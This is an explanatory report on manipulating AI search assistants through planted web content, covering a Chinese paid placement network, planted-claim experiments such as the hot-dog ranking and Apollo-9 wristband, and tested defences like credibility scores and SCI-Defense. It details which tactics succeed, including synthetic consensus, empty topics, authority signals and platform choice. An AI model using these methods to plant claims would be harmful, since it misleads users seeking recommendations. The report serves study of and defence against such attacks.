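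Some assistants also favour their own company's sites. Wenxin, which belongs to the Chinese search company Baidu, gave 24% of its citations to Baidu's domains, 13.7 times the share that the other assistants gave them. Doubao similarly favoured the sites of its owner, ByteDance. The companies may find their own sites easier to index, but whatever the reason, a seller who can post on Baidu's publishing platform, Baijiahao, has a good chance of reaching Wenxin.

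### A paid network on three platforms

*GEOHunter* traces an operation that publishes on the Chinese platforms Baijiahao, Bilibili (a video site that also hosts articles) and 360kuai (a news platform). The researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then took the names of other clients from those accounts' headlines, searched the platforms for those names, and examined every account that turned up.

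The researchers added an account to the network if it had been active since 2025 and had either promoted several clients, used the same headline about a client as another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They then repeated the process with the new accounts' clients. They found 3,755 accounts, analysed 1,985 of them, and estimated that those 1,985 had published 466,357 paid articles, which they call placements.

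Only the two articles that the researchers ordered are known to have been paid for. Just 11% of the placements name an identified client in the headline, and the researchers labeled the rest using headline formats, a trained classifier and the accounts' histories. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels.

In a sample of 72 accounts, the rule for identifying members of the network was only slightly more precise than accepting every account. About 92% of the accounts it accepted belonged to the network, compared with 90% of the whole sample (65 of 72). The rule wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts. The network could therefore be smaller than the count suggests, although the search must also have missed accounts whose headlines named none of the clients searched for.

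### How the accounts built credibility

Accounts used names that suggested a news outlet or a professional expert, and they mixed reposted news and company announcements with the placements so that their feeds resembled trade publications. One Bilibili account with a news-style name and three followers published 915 articles for 44 clients.

The median network account on Bilibili had 9 followers, compared with 913 for the 11 genuine news outlets in the data. With so few followers, the articles there could have had much effect only if search engines and assistants found them. The network's accounts on Baijiahao had more followers, with a median in the thousands. Only 11.5% of those accounts had names in the style of a news outlet, compared with 5.0% of the accounts that the researchers rejected.

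Most of the placements for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary products and services, including consumer goods (36%), health products (17%) and financial services (14%). Between 2024 and 2025, listicles grew from 16% to 57% of the placements on the network's core Bilibili accounts, which exclude those that mainly republish car makers' press releases. Most of the growth came from new accounts. Among accounts with at least ten placements in both years, the median share of listicles rose only from 7% to 10%.

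The lists were written to look carefully judged. An assistant cited one that ranked brands of quercetin, a supplement, by criteria such as "clinical validation and safety certification". The promoted brand came first, with a "lung-clearing effect" supposedly 87% ahead.

The network also produced synthetic consensus on a larger scale than any laboratory experiment has. For one client, a bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements, many of which described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the brand as king. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in the title. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's status as king to commercial promotion.

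After a Chinese television programme showed in March 2026 how GEO services used ranked lists, the number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall, but the headlines changed. The share of core Bilibili placements headlined as rankings fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share headlined with a buyer's question or an answer to one rose from 14% to 22%.

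The bicycle campaign published rankings until September, then switched to other kinds of articles within days. Some of these were "corrections" that called rankings or AI answers misleading, then gave the client's "real" standing. The researchers can't tell whether the network was avoiding scrutiny or its clients had asked for something new. A filter for top-ten headlines would have missed the new articles.

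### How much of the network reached assistants

In October 2026, the researchers asked nine assistants questions like those in the placements' headlines, such as which brand of liver pills is good. They traced the cited pages at three levels. The *strict* level includes only pages written by a known network account. The *extended* level adds pages with a matching headline or byline, to catch copies on other sites. The *broad* level adds every page that names the client, including genuine news and reviews. Of the 1,580 cited pages they could retrieve, 4.5% fell within the strict level, 7.2% within the extended level and 20% within the broad level.

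A second set of 14 questions measured how often answers named the network's client and how often they named a leading brand in the same category. The table combines the two sets.

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
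| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

The researchers conclude that all nine assistants cite pages attributable to the network, but the evidence for ChatGPT comes entirely from the broad level, so its cited pages may all have been genuine coverage. They also tested ChatGPT and Gemini through APIs, with older models such as GPT-4o. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the API and the consumer version shared only 12% of their cited domains for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini, so the results for these two assistants may not reflect what ordinary users see.

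Across the eight assistants in the second set, 52% of 334 answers named the client and 68% named the category leader. The gap is not statistically significant after accounting for the small number of questions (14). More importantly, neither figure measures what the placements achieved, because the researchers have no answers from before the campaigns and no comparison with similar brands that bought no placements. Without the placements, assistants might have named these clients in 50% of answers, which would mean the campaigns achieved almost nothing, or in 5%, which would mean they were very successful.

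Other patterns in the data don't settle whether placements cause assistants to name a client. In the first set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when a cited page did, and 15% of the time otherwise. Placements could cause this difference, but so could a good product that both journalists and assistants mention. Clients that published more placements were no more likely to be named, either in the 14 questions or in a separate test of 40 other clients. That counts against the idea that each extra article helps, though a few well-placed articles might still be enough to get a client named. The researchers say in their abstract that the work demonstrates the placements' effectiveness, but they later describe all their results on assistants, more accurately, as associations.

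The network did worse where an independent record existed. When the researchers asked whether one of the network's clients, a stock-advice firm, was reliable, a fifth of the answers cited a network article defending the firm, but 19 of 25 mentioned that regulators had penalised it. When they asked which GEO vendor to hire, 21 of 25 answers named a vendor that the network promoted.

### Trends in cited listicles

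Marketing firms have published the largest counts of how often Western assistants cite listicles, and they have an interest in the results. In *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, Allsopp (2025) examined 26,283 links that ChatGPT cited in response to 750 prompts about software, products and marketing agencies. Blog posts that listed the "best" options made up 43.8% of the cited pages. Allsopp works for Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers.

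The prompts asked for the best product or agency, so the figure doesn't describe ChatGPT's citations in general. Ahrefs' *67% of ChatGPT’s Top 1,000 Citations Are Off-Limits to Marketers* analyzed the pages ChatGPT cites most and found that Wikipedia accounted for 53%. Search engines may also supply many of the lists. Allsopp looked at 250 Google results pages for software searches and found that 68% included a list whose publisher had ranked itself first.

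The wording of a listicle's title may matter more than its format. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) compared pages from the same website, which removes the effect of the site's reputation. Pages received about 14% more citations for each standard deviation increase in how closely their titles matched a search query. Pages with lists received no more citations than other pages.

Of 3,000 cited "best" lists, 35% were on domains that few high-quality sites link to, and Allsopp considered many of them highly questionable. Allsopp nonetheless advises agencies and software companies to publish lists that promote themselves. In one example from the study, ChatGPT mentioned Kilo, a maker of gym software, alongside Kilo's own announcement that it had won an award from the review site Capterra. Allsopp responded that Ahrefs should publicise more of its own successes.

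Seer Interactive, an agency that advises brands on AI search, reports in *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* that ChatGPT's citations of listicles fell by 30% between December 2025 and January 2026, from 160,000 to 111,000. The agency tracked about 2 million citations from a fixed set of prompts and counted any web address containing "best" or "top" as a listicle.

Most of that fall came from a drop in ChatGPT's citations of all kinds. These fell by 22.7% in the same month, which would account for about 36,000 of the 49,000 lost listicle citations. Listicles slipped from 17.2% to 15.5% of all citations, then recovered to 16.7% in the part of February that the agency had counted. Their share in AI Overviews was flat or rising. These figures don't support the claim that the window is closing.

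Seer Interactive also compared a sample of listicles that gained citations with a sample that lost them. Those that gained citations tended to be recent, to cover 10 to 20 options, and to cite outside ratings or explain their methods. This doesn't necessarily mean ChatGPT favored better work, since one of them was a software company's list that ranked the company itself first and supported the choice with ratings from a review site. The agency recommends this approach to its readers.

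### Cited but not recommended

Google's AI Overviews often cite a self-promoting list without recommending its publisher. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray, who advises companies on search, used Ahrefs' data to examine the overviews for 100 business software searches on three dates from April to June 2026. The overviews cited 323 lists whose publishers promoted themselves, and in 224 cases (69%) they didn't recommend the publisher. For "best LMS for selling courses", for example, the overview repeatedly cited a list in which Oasis LMS had ranked itself first, but recommended four of the rivals on that list.

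Ray suggests that such a list acts as a vote for the publisher's competitors. But the competitors were mostly well-known brands that Google might have recommended anyway, and an overview that names four products can't recommend every company whose list it cites. Ray also attributes the pattern to a recent change at Google but gives no figure from before the change, so the 69% might have been just as high a year earlier.

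*Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires* (Makosiewicz, 2026) describes an experiment with a baseline. Ahrefs published 34 pages promoting either its new conference, Ahrefs Evolve, or its established software, and tracked 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot. Copilot almost never named the conference before the first pages appeared, but named it in 39% of its answers in March and 65% in May. Perplexity's answers barely changed, and ChatGPT never named the conference in response to the same question.

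The company also looked at combinations of assistant and question that had not produced a mention before. Of the new mentions of the conference, 82% came in answers that cited one of the company's own pages, compared with 6% for the software, which other sites already covered widely. So the pages seem to have mattered most for a name that assistants had little other information about. But the company had no similar conference without such pages for comparison, so some of the rise may reflect ordinary publicity as the event approached.

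Even for the conference, the promotion only partly worked. Of the answers that cited a page promoting the conference, 43% didn't mention the event, compared with 11% for the software. The conference appeared in 66% of answers about the best SEO (search engine optimization) conferences but only 16% of those about the best marketing conferences, a broader field with more competition. Citations were also intermittent. Between the first and last time an assistant cited a page for a given question, it cited that page on only about one day in three, so a single-day audit could easily miss a page that had been influencing answers all month.

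## Planted claims and documented cases

*GEOHunter* couldn't measure how much paid placements had achieved, because it had no assistant answers from before the campaigns. Several journalists, marketers and academics have avoided this problem by publishing claims they had made up. If nobody else has ever made a claim, an assistant that repeats its details almost certainly got them, directly or indirectly, from the planted page.

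### Hot dogs and a Google update

In February 2026, the BBC reported a test in which its technology reporter Thomas Germain wrote an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for a personal website with little traffic. The article ranked Germain first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Germain told Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*) that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. According to the BBC article, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), the ranking appeared in the Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT, but Claude "wasn't fooled". It isn't clear whether Claude found the page and doubted it or never found it.

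No accurate information competed with the hot-dog ranking, but Ray, who wrote the *Search Engine Journal* article and had given Germain the idea, tried a subject with an official source. In January 2026, Ray published an AI-written post about a made-up major update to Google's ranking system, adding that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews presented the update as real and repeated the pizza detail. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but noted that it didn't match Google's formal communications.

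The only evidence against the claimed update in Ray's test was the lack of an announcement from Google, which hadn't denied the update either. To use that evidence, an assistant has to know where Google would announce an update and look there. Ray's site may also have had an advantage because many other sites in the search industry link to it.

### Why an empty topic is an easy case

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that search data for the hot-dog topic show a flat line, which makes the topic easy to dominate. The planted page didn't have to outrank a better page or contradict another source. The question also helped, because anyone who asks which technology journalist eats the most hot dogs seems to assume there is an answer.

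It is usually reasonable for an assistant to believe the only page on a trivial subject, such as a small contest, because few people bother to lie about one. Believing the only page about a product is much riskier, because sellers have a reason to lie.

Sellers can also create empty topics by launching a supplement, trademarking an ingredient or founding an award under a name that nobody else has written about. If a user asks whether the award is respected, the assistant may find only the organiser's own pages. But success on an empty topic doesn't show that a planted page could get a product into the answer to a general question, such as which sleep supplement is best.

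Even the hot-dog topic became harder to manipulate once other people had written about it. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article about a later contest, but the assistant kept naming Germain as champion. Germain thinks this happened because the BBC and several blogs had already repeated the original ranking. If so, a respected outlet strengthened a false claim by reporting that it was false. But this was a single attempt, and the assistant may have favored Germain's page for other reasons.

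### A company with four conflicting stories

Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, gave assistants a choice of several accounts of Xarumei, an invented maker of luxury paperweights. Xarumei's AI-generated website priced one paperweight at $8,251. Makosiewicz asked eight AI products 56 questions, mostly through their APIs. The questions made false assumptions, such as that a celebrity had endorsed the paperweights.

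At first, the website was the only source. Two ChatGPT models answered 53 or 54 of the questions correctly. Gemini and Google's AI Mode often did not treat the company as real, and Claude always answered that it didn't exist. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi.

Makosiewicz then added a page of official answers to the company's site, denying the false claims, and planted three stories elsewhere. A blog described 23 "master artisans" and endorsements from Emma Stone and Elon Musk. On Reddit, a supposed insider described a workshop in Seattle. A post presented as an investigation on Medium, a site where anyone can publish, debunked the most obvious lies but added new ones, including a made-up founder, Portland warehouse and production figures.

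Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, AI Mode and Copilot relied on the Medium article over the official answers. Gemini had earlier suggested the company might be fictional, but now named its founder and said it had about nine employees. Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in 37% to 39% of their answers. The ChatGPT models did so in less than 7% and cited the official page in 84%.

The planted stories contradicted one another, so this wasn't a case of synthetic consensus. Makosiewicz thinks the Medium article gained trust by correcting obvious lies first. That is plausible, but the article also had a different format and included figures withheld from the official page. An assistant looking for the number of paperweights sold could find a figure only in the planted stories.

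A critique in Search Engine Journal objects that the test can't show how assistants treat a brand, because the brand didn't exist and its official page was as fictional as the other three. The critique adds that Claude's perfect score for scepticism may mean only that Claude didn't or couldn't read the website.

The scoring also rewarded assistants for accepting the company's own statements. When asked about a rumoured lawsuit, ChatGPT called the rumour false because the company's site said it had never faced one. That counted as a success, but a real company might falsely deny a lawsuit, and in credibility laundering the seller is often the least trustworthy source.

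### An invented protocol and ten more topics

Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test in April 2026. They wrote articles on three subjects, published each on nine platforms where ordinary users can post, and questioned ten assistants every day for a week. The first subject was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented method for spacecraft fuel tanks credited to an invented institute. The second was an invented keyboard, and the third was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which they added a made-up statistic.

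| Subject | Assistants that cited the articles | Later answers citing them | Later answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Real debate | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The last two columns cover only the assistants that cited the articles, starting from the day each first did so. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a detail. DeepSeek and Qwen never cited the protocol articles. Perplexity cited them in 37% of its later answers without repeating a planted detail, while Doubao repeated a planted detail in 66% of its later answers. These counts don't distinguish answers that endorsed a detail from those that questioned it.

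The results suggest that existing coverage protects a topic from planted claims, but the topics also differed in novelty and in the kind of question asked. Liu and colleagues say they can't isolate a single cause.

Besides the protocol, the researchers invented ten more topics, including a snack shop, a television show and a toy, and published three posts about each. At least one assistant cited or repeated the posts on nine of the ten. The exception was a scented storage box, apparently because the assistants misread its name. Of 2,100 answers, 29% contained a planted detail.

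Planted details appeared least often in answers about the three consumer products, at 0%, 17% and 18%, compared with 24% to 56% for the other seven topics. Competition from real products may be one reason. DeepSeek did not cite the planted posts on any of the ten topics. It also spread its citations more widely than the other assistants, so posts on a few chosen platforms may have been less likely to reach it.

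The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. In five further tests, the researchers wrote pairs of conflicting articles about little-visited travel destinations. They put one article on a platform that assistants often cited and the other on a platform they rarely or never cited. In every test, the first citation or repeated detail came from the often-cited platform. On one rarely cited platform, it took 20 posts to get any response. On a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 posts got no citations within a week.

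Assistants repeated the hot-dog ranking from Germain's personal website within a day, so publishing on a personal site isn't always a handicap. However, the destinations were real places that other pages may have covered. Also, most of the assistants Liu and colleagues tested were not among those that repeated the hot-dog ranking.

All the planted articles contained at least three signs of authority, such as statistics, attributed quotations or outside links. The experiment shows that assistants will cite an institute that doesn't exist, but it can't show whether the invented institute helped, because there were no versions without these signs.

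The researchers also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique called PedoSAT. Within 28 minutes of the payment, the vendor had placed 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had posted about unrelated businesses. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented terms. The test shows that the service can work, but one purchase and one assistant are too few to estimate how often it does.

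### The wristband on Chinese television

China's annual consumer rights broadcast in March 2026 included a test in a crowded market. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”*, which carries the broadcaster's text, describes how an industry insider invented a wristband called the Apollo-9. GEO software then wrote more than ten articles about it, which included "quantum entanglement sensing", user feedback and a rating that ranked it first in the industry.

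Two hours after the software published two of the articles, the insider asked an assistant about the Apollo-9 by name. The assistant repeated the quantum claim and said the wristband would suit older people. As with the hot-dog ranking, there was no independent coverage of the topic.

Over three days, the insider published eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one user review, all written by the software. The insider then asked assistants to recommend a health wristband. The question didn't name a product this time. Two assistants recommended the Apollo-9 and placed it near the top of their lists, although it was competing with real wristbands.

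This is the best evidence from a live test that planted reviews and rankings can put a product into a general recommendation, but the broadcast didn't name the two assistants or report how many other assistants had failed to recommend the wristband. The test also didn't include 11 ordinary advertisements for comparison, so the result may have come from the number of articles rather than their presentation as expert reviews and rankings.

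Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that ByteDance said its assistant Doubao was unaffected, and that Alibaba said the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model was unaffected. Alibaba's statement could be true even if Qwen had recommended the wristband, because planted pages change a model's input without changing its reasoning ability.

One vendor told the broadcaster's reporters that it aimed to complete the "chain of evidence", so that a model comparing several sources would put the client first. The vendor was selling synthetic consensus. The software's operator said that some clients would also pay to damage a competitor. If an assistant learned to distrust every product promoted by suspicious pages, sellers could harm honest rivals by planting such pages for the rivals' products.

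### False claims that borrowed academic authority

The researcher Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted two preprints about it, neither of them peer reviewed, on SciProfiles, a social network for academics. ThePrint reports that the supposed author worked at a university that doesn't exist, the acknowledgements thanked Starfleet Academy, and one paper stated that "this entire paper is made up".

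By mid-April 2024, within weeks of the posting, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist, and Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000. The papers were formatted like medical research, and the assistants presented the condition as real even though the papers' own text refuted it.

According to NDTV, researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the fake preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. Readers normally assume that the authors and reviewers of a journal article have checked its references. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the citations suggest that the scientists hadn't read the preprints. The *Cureus* article therefore gave the condition a form of human approval that an assistant could reasonably trust.

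Google's AI Overviews made a similar mistake with "Kyloren syndrome", a disease from a parody paper about mitochondria. The Decoder found that the overview presented the disease as medical fact, while ChatGPT's search identified the paper as satire and Perplexity didn't cite it. Little else had been written about either disease, so these cases don't show that a fake paper could overturn standard advice on a common illness.

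Some false claims acquire several sources without anyone planning it. In 2025, Perplexity told Ray about a September "Perspective" update to Google's rankings, citing two marketing agencies' blogs. No such update had taken place. The story spread to other websites, and months later ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews were still describing the update's effects. Ray's theory is that the story began as a fabrication in one AI-written article, which automated sites then copied. The number of apparent sources grew, but none had independent evidence of an update.

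Germain also describes commercial cases. In one, answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online. But Germain overstates the problem in the interview by saying that in about 44% of cases ChatGPT cites a company's own post ranking itself first. Germain seems to have misread Allsopp's figure, which counted "best" lists from publishers of all kinds.

### Responses by Google and other AI companies

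Google blamed the hot-dog result on "data voids", subjects on which little reliable information exists, and said it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in these cases. Germain says Google and OpenAI already knew about the problem when the BBC contacted them. During the Scientific American interview, the host searched for the best traffic police at hula-hooping, another subject Germain had made up, and an AI Overview still appeared, describing two of the officers Germain had invented.

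Hiding the overview would make sense for a question that only one website can answer. It would do little about the Apollo-9, because there is plenty of information about health wristbands. It could also remove accurate answers about small businesses that few people have written about.

Ray saw a different approach in a paid version of ChatGPT. When asked about a real Google update in March 2026, the model added the names of two respected specialists to its searches and limited some searches to those specialists' pages. The free version behaved differently. This is a single example, and the approach works only where the model can already identify reliable sources.

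Publicity can correct a particular falsehood. The chatbots began to change their answers about bixonimania after Osmanovic Thunström wrote about the experiment, probably because they could now find pages calling the condition fake. Those pages wouldn't help with other invented diseases.

### The Chinese campaign

China had no specific rules on GEO at the time of the broadcast. At the end of April 2026, the country's internet regulator began a four-month campaign against AI misuse, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The market regulator announced a six-month campaign on internet advertising the same month, according to GMT8 Press' *The State Administration for Market Regulation* (2026).

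China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, listed "AI data poisoning" among its targets. In July, its *中央网信办专项行动* (2026) reported that the campaign's first phase had removed more than 6 million pieces of content and penalised over 26,000 accounts. Officials in Zhejiang province had AI companies make changes to address poisoning, and officials in Jiangsu opened a channel for reporting it. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives later figures of 5.61 million pieces of content and 49,000 accounts.

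These totals also cover offences such as face-swapping, impersonation and violent content, so they don't show how many planted reviews or rankings the authorities removed. They don't show whether assistants' answers improved, either. An assistant may keep citing a page for a while after it is removed. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, and citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted protocol articles over the next four days.

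Reporting suggests that the trade adapted. In June, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that the business had never disappeared and that the broadcast had made more people aware of it. Vendors that once offered to influence models' answers now advertised "source management" and more accurate brand descriptions. Their keenest customers included smaller brands and makers of health products, which have high profit margins and less developed industry standards.

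The vendors usually show that they have delivered by running a simple version of the tests above. They ask an assistant a question before the campaign, when the brand is missing from the answer, and again afterwards, when it appears. In August, Caixin Global (2026) reported that the risk from GEO abuse was still growing sharply, particularly in financial markets, where investors have begun to ask chatbots about companies instead of reading their filings.

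## Tests of defences

Officials and platforms can remove planted pages, but a page that reports a real award from a lax organiser usually breaks no rule. An assistant's developers can also change how it treats the pages it finds. The easiest change is to add a sentence to its prompt, while checking the organiser behind an award takes much more work.

### Instructions to be sceptical

Such instructions had mixed results in the experiments already described. A prompt to treat web content as potentially hostile made planted pages less successful overall, but on Gemini 3 Flash it didn't help against citation chains. Telling models to ignore prestige reduced the effect of swapping papers' credentials but not the effect of inflating them. A checklist of the exact statistical checks to make helped models tell valid figures from impossible ones, but it also lowered Claude Opus's and Claude Sonnet's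 trust in the valid ones. A general warning doesn't identify the bad pages. A model that can't already tell good pages from bad can follow the warning only by judging every page more strictly, so it rejects good sources along with bad ones.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured both losses in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*. They took 88 questions with ten web pages each and rewrote one page per question with each of seven GEO methods, which gave 616 test cases. A ranking model picked five of the ten pages, and an assistant used them to write an answer with citations. An attack counted as a success if the answer cited the rewritten page. The rewrites were meant to keep the original facts, so an attack could succeed even if everything on the page was true.

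The researchers then added a warning about wording that seems designed to manipulate the choice of sources, and advised the assistant to prefer corroborated claims. GPT-5.5 cited the rewritten page in 36.4% of answers, down from 45.5%, a relative fall of 20%. Its citations of the other pages also fell by 20%, so the warning made it cite less without making it more selective. Claude Opus 4.8 became slightly more selective, with citations falling by 9% for the rewritten page and 1% for the others. The other three models' citations hardly changed.

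Instructions had more effect when they included facts about the sources. For example, Zhang and colleagues restated each observer's record and gave the model a rule for weighing it. A credibility score supplies such facts concisely.

### Credibility scores

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to use credibility labels on documents, a method they called *credibility-aware generation*. They started from existing collections of questions, answers and documents. A search model scored each document's relevance to its question, and the researchers converted the scores into labels of high, medium or low credibility. They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that referred to the labels. Finally, they trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to produce these explanations from the question and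 the labelled documents alone.

In the tests, the label could also reflect a document's age and source. With levels numbered from 1 (low) to 3 (high), the rule was

credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T/threshold⌋, 1), S),

where R is relevance, T is the document's age when the user asks the question, and S is the reliability of the source. A highly relevant article from a reliable newspaper that is one and a half times the age threshold gets a 2. The same article from an unreliable site gets a 1, because relevance can't make up for a bad source.

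One test was a news quiz with 480 multiple-choice questions. When three quarters of the articles were fake, a standard Mistral model answered 20.4% of the questions correctly without source reliability labels and 31.5% with them. The trained Mistral model did best, but still answered only 61.3% correctly with the labels. The researchers had generated the fake articles themselves, so they could label every fake article's source as unreliable and every real one's as reliable. A deployed assistant would have to judge the sources itself.

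Wrong labels greatly reduced accuracy in another test, where the labels reflected only relevance. Replacing the search model's labels with correct ones raised a trained Llama model's accuracy by an average of 14.4 percentage points on three sets of questions, and from 34.0% to 62.6% on the hardest set. Schuster and colleagues' fine-tuning against repetition also showed that training can change how a model weighs its sources, but the model still depends on whoever supplies the labels.

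Deleting low-rated documents is riskier than labelling them. On the news quiz, ChatGPT scored 40.8% with labels but 29.1% when the researchers deleted the low-rated documents. This is surprising because deletion should have removed the fake articles. Some real articles may also have been rated low for poor relevance.

### Who sets the scores

There is no standard scale for credibility, as Srba and colleagues point out, so each developer has to choose one. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) set the scores by hand, giving peer-reviewed work 0.95, government pages 0.90, organisations' reports 0.70, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30. They then multiplied each document's similarity to the query by its score.

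This scoring could help a lax award. A trade association's awards page with a similarity of 0.80 would score 0.56 if it counted as an organisation's report. A blog by someone who tested the supplements might match the query better, at 0.90, but would score only 0.45. The peer-reviewed *Cureus* article that cited the invented disease bixonimania would have received the top rating.

The researchers tested the method with ten questions and 120 health documents, including ten they wrote to mislead. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. But the misleading documents still filled 14 of the 50 top-five places, down from 16, and they gained places on two questions. These documents were correctly labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. Misleading documents with falsely high labels were harder to suppress.

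A system can also estimate reliability from how often sources agree, as in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024). In this method, every source answers the same questions and starts with an equal vote. The system provisionally treats the answer with the most votes as correct. A source's reliability *w* is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, and its vote in the next round has a weight of *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. With nine sources, one that matches 90% of the winning answers gets a weight of 7.1, and one that matches 10% gets −0.1. The voting repeats until the weights settle.

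Hwang and colleagues simulated nine sources, some right 90% of the time and the others 10%. Their method still performed well as the number of bad sources rose to seven, while simple majority voting became much less accurate once there were more than four. They also used Google News to check claims by real people. The method estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, against 16.5% according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For an account on X that posted breaking news, the estimate was 66.0% and the true figure 73.8%. They warn that specialised topics are harder because fewer sources cover them.

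Synthetic consensus could make the method give false sources more weight than honest ones. Suppose one seller controls six of the nine sources and has them all give the same false answers, while the three honest sources agree with one another. The six win every vote, so each gets a weight of 8 and each honest source gets −1, and further rounds don't correct this.

*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) updates sources' reliability scores from users' feedback, which a seller might be able to fake. *CrEst* (2025) estimates the credibility of individual documents without human labels, and reports better answers than the methods it was compared with. Scoring documents individually at least prevents a seller from benefiting from a whole site's score by getting a claim published there.

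### Detectors of manipulative wording

A detector checks the text itself, so it can work on a page from an unknown source. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looks for product listings written to persuade the reader rather than describe the product. A language model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasive techniques: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, comparisons that disparage rivals, and stories that lead to a verdict.

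The overall score is the higher of a weighted average and a figure based on the strongest device. If that device's score, *m*, is at least 0.65, the figure is 0.5 + 0.6(*m* − 0.65). The system flags any listing with an overall score of 0.55 or more and moves it to the bottom of the ranking. A device scoring 0.8 is therefore enough on its own to get a listing flagged, since it gives 0.59, but one scoring 0.7 gives only 0.53. Two smaller checks look for strange strings of text and exaggerated relevance.

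The researchers tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 attacks. In each, a model had repeatedly rewritten a piece of reasoning or a fake review to push a product or web page up the ranking. SCI-Defense caught 90% of the reasoning attacks and 96% of the fake reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted their target into the top three. On a subset of the attacks, paraphrasing every listing blocked nearly as many as SCI-Defense did, but it pushed 43 of 1,078 honest listings out of the top three, compared with 6 for SCI-Defense.

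Even a false alarm rate of 1.2% can be a problem when manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of a shop's 10,000 listings are manipulated. A detector that catches 93% of them will flag 93 manipulated listings and about 119 honest ones, so more than half of its flags will be wrong.

Many of those sellers may have real credentials to mention. When the researchers removed the authority score, false alarms fell from 1.2% to 0.5%, and the system caught just as many of the main attacks. They kept the score because it was meant to catch text full of invented endorsements, another kind of attack, and the system caught all 120 cases of it.

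The detector often missed subtler manipulation. It caught 70% of rewrites that added invented expert quotations, but only 2% to 3% of those that adopted a confident tone or added statistics, and 1 of 120 texts that listed every conceivable use for a product. It was less reliable on informational web pages, where it caught half of the reasoning attacks, than on shopping listings. GPT-4o mini wrote the attacks, ranked the results and judged the wording. Using one model for all three tasks may have made detection easier, although a GPT-4o judge gave similar results on a sample. TopCited.ai, an AI search company listed among the paper's affiliations, already uses the system.

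SCI-Defense would do little about the supplement maker's award. Its instructions tell the judge to give a low score to a single factual certification, which is sensible because honest sellers often state such facts. A plain statement that the supplement won a prize should therefore pass too, even if nobody tested the pills.

Li and colleagues' defence, GEO Defender, learns from examples what rewritten pages look like. Its first part is a small ranking model. Let π₀ be the probability that the original ranking model gives a page, and π the probability after training. The correction is

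r = log(π/π₀).

If training lowers a rewritten page from 20% to 5% and raises an honest page from 10% to 15%, the correction is −1.39 for the rewritten page and 0.41 for the honest one. Training rewards a wide gap between these corrections. It also penalises unequal corrections among honest pages, which helps preserve their original order.

The second part is a set of written rules for the assistant about which sources to trust. A model wrote and revised these rules by comparing answers that avoided the rewritten page with answers that cited it or dropped good sources. Both parts used only 36 training cases.

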